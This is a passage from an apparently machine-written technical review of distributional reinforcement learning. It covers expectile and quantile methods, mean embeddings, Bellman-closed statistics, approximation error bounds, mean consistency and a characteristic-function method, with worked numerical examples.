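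Tano and colleagues proposed a "Laplace code" in which every unit learns independently with the ordinary learning rule. The units differ in their discount factors and in the reward sizes they respond to. An inverse Laplace transform, which a fixed linear readout can approximate, recovers the probability of each reward at each future time. When an episode can contain several rewards, the units must also differ in how long they remember past rewards. The code avoids a difficult computation but needs on the order of N³ units where the expectile code needs N. When Tano and colleagues applied a decoder built for expectiles to a simulation of the Laplace code, it recovered the reward distribution fairly well, provided the units' sensitivities had adapted to the available rewards. The successful decoding in the Nature study is therefore not specific evidence for an expectile code.

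How long imputation takes depends on the implementation. With 11 expectiles and the solver running in parallel on several processors, Rowland and colleagues found ER-DQN's training time comparable to QR-DQN's. Jullien, Deffayet and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Dual Expectile-Quantile Regression*, found solver-based imputation about 25 times slower in their set-up. They avoid the solver by learning quantiles and expectiles together. The quantiles can serve as samples in the next target, and the expectiles keep the efficiency of a squared loss. On a five-game subset of Atari, their method matched the scores of an implicit quantile network trained with the Huber loss. The implicit quantile network's predicted distributions collapsed towards their means, as expected from the type error, but their method's distributions kept their spread. The equal scores suggest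 that, in these games, preserving the spread improved the predicted distributions more than it improved play.

*Distributional Bellman Operators over Mean Embeddings* (Wenliang, Delétang, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for imputation during learning. Its algorithm stores a mean embedding, which is a list of averages of fixed functions of the return, such as S-shaped curves centred on different values. Let φ(g) be the list of function values at a return g. For each reward r, the algorithm finds in advance the matrix B that makes B φ(g) as close as possible to φ(r + γg) over a range of returns. Averaging is linear, so the same matrix also updates the stored averages. If U is the list of averages at the next state, the target for the current state is B U, averaged over the possible rewards and next states.

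If φ(g) consists of just 1 and g, the matrix is exact and the update is the ordinary Bellman equation. For S-shaped curves the match is only approximate, so the method avoids imputation but introduces a fitting error. Wenliang and colleagues bounded the resulting error in the averages for one simple family of functions and showed that this error vanishes as the number of functions grows.

In tabular tests, each update of the linear method was at least 100 times faster than an expectile update with imputation, and the recovered distributions were closer to the true ones in Cramér distance. Finding the matrices took between 0.1 and 4 seconds, once per problem. A deep version with 401 S-shaped functions had higher mean and median scores than C51 and QR-DQN on the 57 Atari games, and came close to the implicit quantile network. It also processed slightly more frames per second than QR-DQN. Bell-shaped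 functions did worse than S-shaped ones. The Atari comparison did not include ER-DQN, so it does not show whether the linear method plays better than the expectile agent or only needs less computation.

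## Which statistics can be learned exactly

Imputation and mean embeddings both introduce errors because the statistics stored at the next state usually don't contain all the information required for the update. The mean is an exception, since the ordinary Bellman equation updates it exactly. In 2019, Rowland and colleagues asked which other statistics can be updated exactly.

### Bellman closed sets

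A set of statistics is Bellman closed if, in every Markov decision process, the same formula gives their values at a state from the reward, the discount factor and their values at the next states. An agent can learn such a set exactly without imputing any distributions.

The second moment, which is the average of the squared return, is not closed alone, but it is closed together with the mean. If the reward is r and the return from the next state is Z, then

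E[(r + γZ)²] = r² + 2rγ E[Z] + γ² E[Z²]

In the earlier example, the reward is 1, γ is 0.5, and the two equally likely successors have means 2 and 8 and second moments 8 and 64. The formula gives 5 for the first successor and 25 for the second, which average to a second moment of 15. Subtracting the squared mean, 3.5², leaves 2.75, the variance given earlier.

The binomial theorem expands (r + γZ)ᵏ in the same way, so the kth moment depends only on next-state moments up to the kth. The first K moments are therefore Bellman closed for every K. Sobel showed in 1982 that the mean and variance can be computed this way.

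The median is not closed. Suppose a state leads to one of two others with equal probability, with no reward or discounting. In one version, the first successor's returns are uniform on {0, 1, 2} and the second's are uniform on {2, 3, 10}. In another, the first successor's returns are uniform on {0, 1, 5} and the second's are always 3. The successors' medians are 1 and 3 in both versions, but the starting state's median is 2 in the first version and 3 in the second, so no formula based only on the successors' medians can be right in both.

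Storing more quantiles does not solve the problem, because Rowland and colleagues gave a counterexample for any number of them. With two quantiles, at levels 1/4 and 3/4, the counterexample compares two cases, each with two successor states. In the first case, returns are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at one successor and from 0.5 to 1.5 at the other. In the second, each successor has two equally likely returns, 0.25 and 0.75 at one and 0.75 and 1.25 at the other. The stored quantiles are the same in both cases, but the lower quantile of an equal mixture of the two successors' returns is, by the usual convention, 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

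### Why only moments qualify

Theorem 4.3 of the 2019 paper covers finite sets of statistics of the form E[h(Z)], where Z is the return and each h is a fixed function. Such a set is Bellman closed only if it is equivalent to the first L moments, for some L. The two sets are equivalent if each statistic is a weighted sum of the moments plus a constant, and each moment is a weighted sum of the statistics plus a constant.

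The proof starts with a next state whose return is certain to be x. Its statistics are h₁(x), …, h_K(x), and the current state's statistics are the same functions evaluated at r + γx. Mixing several such cases averages the statistics on both sides, so the formula connecting them has to be linear:

h_k(r + γx) = a₀ + a₁h₁(x) + … + a_K h_K(x)

The coefficients may depend on r and γ but not on x. Different rewards shift the function by different amounts, and weighted sums of just K + 1 functions must reproduce every shifted copy. Few functions allow this. A function with a kink, for example, does not, because each shift moves the kink to a different place.

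A theorem that Engert published in 1970 identifies the functions whose shifted copies can all be built from a finite set of functions. They are sums of terms xˡe^(λx), a power of x times an exponential, where λ can be complex, which allows sine and cosine waves. Discounting rules out the exponentials because it turns e^(λx) into e^(γλx), then e^(γ²λx), and so on, and no finite set can contain them all. Powers of x remain because discounting only multiplies them by a constant. Shifting a power produces all the lower ones, so a closed set that includes the third moment must also account for the first and second.

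### What an agent can optimise exactly

Without discounting, exponential statistics can also be learned exactly. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) studied which objectives an agent can optimise exactly by dynamic programming in undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and picks the best action at each state.

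They proved that the only qualifying objectives that vary continuously with the return distribution are the mean, the exponential utilities, and objectives that rank distributions the same way as one of these. An exponential utility is (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)], where Z is the return. A negative λ makes the agent avoid risk. At λ = −1, an equal chance of 0 or 2 has a utility of about 0.57, below its mean of 1.

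The proof uses two conditions. First, mixing two return distributions with a third in the same proportions must not reverse their ranking. Quantiles fail this condition. By a classic result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, this condition and continuity together imply that the objective ranks distributions by the average of some function of the return. Second, adding the same reward to both returns must not reverse their ranking. The second moment fails this condition, even though an agent can evaluate it exactly. It ranks a guaranteed return of −3 above a guaranteed return of 2, since 9 exceeds 4, but an earlier reward of 5 changes these returns to 2 and 7 and reverses the order. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy both conditions.

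This limits what distributional methods can do about risk. Choosing actions at each state by a common risk measure, the average of the worst 10% of returns, does not guarantee the best policy, even if the agent stores complete distributions. Adding the reward collected so far to the state makes exact optimisation possible but requires much more computation. With discounting, exponential utilities also cannot be optimised exactly unless λ changes at every step, and the best policy then depends on the time as well as the state. Marthe and colleagues conclude that distributional learning must have other benefits, such as more stable training.

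### Statistics that are not expectations

Some Bellman closed statistics fall outside the 2019 theorem. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that the maximum possible return is closed, although it is not the expectation of any function of the return. To compute it, the agent takes the largest value of r + γ × (next state's maximum) over every reward and next state that can occur. The minimum works the same way.

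The maximum is hard to estimate because an agent learning from experience only samples next states. If it misses the state with the highest return, its estimate is too low, and no other sample gives an overestimate to offset this. Cho and colleagues therefore also require a set of statistics to be Bellman unbiased, meaning that some formula combining the values from a fixed number of sampled next states is correct on average.

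The mean and variance meet this requirement. Suppose two equally likely next states have mean returns of 2 and 8 and variances of 4 and 0, so the mixture has a variance of 11. The agent samples two next states independently and adds the average of their variances to half the squared difference between their means. This gives 20 if the samples differ and 4 or 0 if they are the same, which averages to 11. The formula printed in the 2025 paper divides by the number of samples instead of that number minus one, and would average 6.5.

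The categorical method's statistics are unbiased but not closed, and quantiles are neither unbiased nor closed. Cho and colleagues also prove that no finite set of extra statistics can make a quantile closed. They write that the 2019 proof implicitly treated quantiles as expectations, but it covers quantiles separately, using the counterexample above.

Their main theorem is that only moments meet both requirements, even if the statistics don't have to be expectations. Taken literally, its wording excludes the mean and variance, which the paper uses as an example, because the variance involves the square of the mean. The result makes sense if it also allows statistics that carry the same information as moments.

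Moments are awkward to learn in practice because, as Wenliang and colleagues remarked in 2023, their sizes differ widely. If returns can reach 100, the first moment is at most 100 but the fifth can reach 10 billion, so errors in the fifth could dominate training. Cho and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the nth moment by Hⁿ⁻¹, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With rewards between 0 and 1, every rescaled moment is at most H. They prove that their algorithm explores efficiently, but the guarantee covers only the mean return the agent loses while learning. Learning a few moments exactly also leaves much of the distribution's shape unknown.

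### How large the errors are

The categorical method stores probabilities, but these are equivalent to the averages described earlier, one for each pair of neighbouring grid values. Rowland and colleagues proved this by showing that projecting a distribution onto the grid leaves all these averages unchanged, and that no two distributions on the grid have the same averages.

The averaged functions have kinks, so the set is not closed. On the grid 0, 4 and 8, a return that is always 2 has the same averages, 1/2 and 1, as a return that is equally likely to be 0 or 4. After a reward of 3 with γ = 0.5, the first return is always 4 and the second is equally likely to be 3 or 5. The correct averages are now 0 and 1 for the first and 1/8 and 7/8 for the second. The categorical method computes 1/8 and 7/8 for both, because it stores a return that is always 2 as an equal chance of 0 or 4.

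Rowland and colleagues bounded the average error over all the stored statistics, at whichever state and action it is largest. For K evenly spaced grid values that cover every possible return, the categorical error is at most

γ / (2(1 − γ)(K − 1))

With 51 grid values, this bound is 0.09 at γ = 0.9 but 0.99 at γ = 0.99. The statistics lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 0.99 guarantees almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, it takes 551 grid values to bring the bound back to 0.09. The result still improves on the 2018 error bound, which at γ = 0.9 implies only that the average error is below about 0.42 and shrinks in proportion to 1/√(K − 1).

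For K quantiles and rewards between −R and R, the preprint of the 2019 paper gives a bound of

2R(5 − 2γ) / ((1 − γ)²K)

The error here is in units of return. With R = 1 and the 200 quantiles of QR-DQN, the bound is 3.2 at γ = 0.9, where returns lie between −10 and 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 302, which exceeds the width of the range of returns, −100 to 100. The derivation bounds each projection's error at twice the value that Marthe and colleagues quote from the same paper. Using their smaller value halves the bound at γ = 0.99 to 151, which is still of little use.

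Bounds of this kind can be much tighter in other settings. Marthe and colleagues derived one for tasks without discounting and tested it on a 70-step chain with a coin-toss reward at each step. With 1,000 quantiles, the bound was about twice the actual error.

Both 2019 bounds shrink to zero as K grows, but they cover the average error, and the error in a single statistic can stay large. With five quantiles, for example, the quantile method gets the median wrong at a state that leads to a good successor with probability 0.49 and a bad one with probability 0.51. The good successor returns 1 with probability 0.91 and 0 otherwise, and the bad one returns −1 with probability 0.91 and 0 otherwise. The lowest and highest quantiles are at levels 0.1 and 0.9, so neither successor's quantiles reflect its 9% chance of returning 0. The method therefore estimates the median at the first state as −γ,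 when it should be 0. The other four quantiles are correct. With more quantiles, suitably smaller probabilities produce the same error of γ in the median, while the average error falls to γ/K.

The categorical method has the same weakness. At γ = 2/3, a guaranteed return halfway between two grid values can make one of the averages at the previous state wrong by 1/6, however fine the grid. A finer grid reduces rounding errors, but it also makes each average depend on smaller differences between returns.

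These examples use returns that jump between separate values. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that every reward has a continuous density that is positive throughout the interior of its range, which excludes scores that come in whole points. Under this assumption, they prove that the error of every quantile is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the true quantiles over a probability step of 1/(2K). That change goes to zero as K grows, so the largest error does too.

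Using more quantiles could also make sampling noise worse, because the outermost ones depend on rarer outcomes. In July 2026, Cheng and colleagues bounded the worst sampling error by a multiple of √(K/n), up to a logarithmic factor, for K quantiles and n simulated transitions from each state and action. Cheng and Zhang showed in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) that the bound need not grow with K if the reward densities stay above some positive level. If the densities fall smoothly to zero at both ends of the range, the 1- and 2-Wasserstein errors still do not grow with K. They also constructed a problem in which no method can avoid this growth for higher-order Wasserstein distances, which give more weight to the largest errors.

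### Learning the mean correctly

An agent that chooses actions by their mean return needs accurate means but may not need an accurate distribution. Rowland and colleagues therefore checked which methods are mean consistent, which means they still learn the expected return exactly.

The categorical method learns the mean exactly as long as no target falls outside the grid. The 2018 proof for control already relied on this. The new argument is that the method's averages then determine the mean, which is closed. On the grid 0, 4 and 8, the mean is 8 minus four times the sum of the two averages. In the worked example, the averages are 1/4 and 7/8, so the mean is 3.5, which is the true value.

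The expectile method is mean consistent whenever it includes the 1/2-expectile, because any distribution imputed from the stored values then has the right mean.

The quantile method does not always learn the mean exactly. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 0.025. With five quantiles, the highest is at level 0.9, so all five are 0 for the first action. The agent therefore estimates that action's mean as 0 and chooses the second, although the first gives twice as much reward on average. With more quantiles, the method can still miss outcomes, but only rarer ones. With 200 quantiles, for example, a 1 in 800 chance of a reward of 1,000 adds 1.25 to the mean but does not change any of the quantiles.

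Rowland and colleagues also built a five-state problem in which the two established methods, categorical and quantile, choose the wrong action. One action leads to an exponentially distributed reward with mean 1 and a long upper tail. The other leads to its mirror image, with a maximum of 1.85, a mean of 0.85 and a long lower tail. The categorical method, on a grid of 0, 1 and 2, cuts off both tails and estimates the means as about 0.86 and 1.01. The quantile method also misses the tails. The expectile method learns both means and chooses correctly.

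Mean consistency describes what a method eventually learns, but a biased method can still do better with limited data. Cheng and colleagues cite later work in which Rowland and others found that the quantile method can estimate mean returns more accurately than classical learning, because its lower sampling noise can outweigh its bias.

### Using every frequency at once

The proof of the 2019 theorem rules out finite sets of exponentials, but an infinite set can still be closed. One example is the characteristic function of a return Z, φ(ω) = E[e^(iωZ)], where i is the square root of −1 and ω is a frequency. This function determines the whole distribution. For a fixed reward r, the updated characteristic function is e^(iωr) φ(γω), so the value at each frequency depends on the next state's value at a lower frequency. Any finite list of frequencies would omit some of those values.

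*φTD* (Mousseau, Kastner and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing a distribution with adjustable parameters, which gives φ at any frequency. Training compares the prediction with the target at randomly chosen frequencies ω. If the squared difference is weighted in proportion to 1/ω², the weighted total over all frequencies equals the squared Cramér distance, up to a constant factor. Training therefore moves the prediction towards the Cramér projection of the target, without needing a formula for that projection.

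On a fixed grid, if the method converges, it converges to the categorical method's fixed point. When the points have equal weights, its expected updates match those of the quantile method, apart from the step size. It can also learn the positions and weights of the points together, which neither established method does.

Mousseau and colleagues tested this on a prediction task with four kinds of reward distribution. For Gaussian rewards, the 1-Wasserstein error was 0.283 for the categorical method, 0.200 for the quantile method and 0.132 for points with free positions and weights. The free points had lower error than both established methods on two of the other three distributions, but higher error on the heavy-tailed Cauchy mixture, at 0.432 against 0.407 and 0.398. Their method with equally weighted points had lower error than both established methods on all four. Each prediction concerned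 a single reward, so the task did not test whether errors build up over repeated Bellman updates. In small video games, several versions of their method matched or outscored an agent that learns only the mean. With free positions and weights, the set of possible distributions is not convex, and Mousseau and colleagues leave open under which conditions learning converges.
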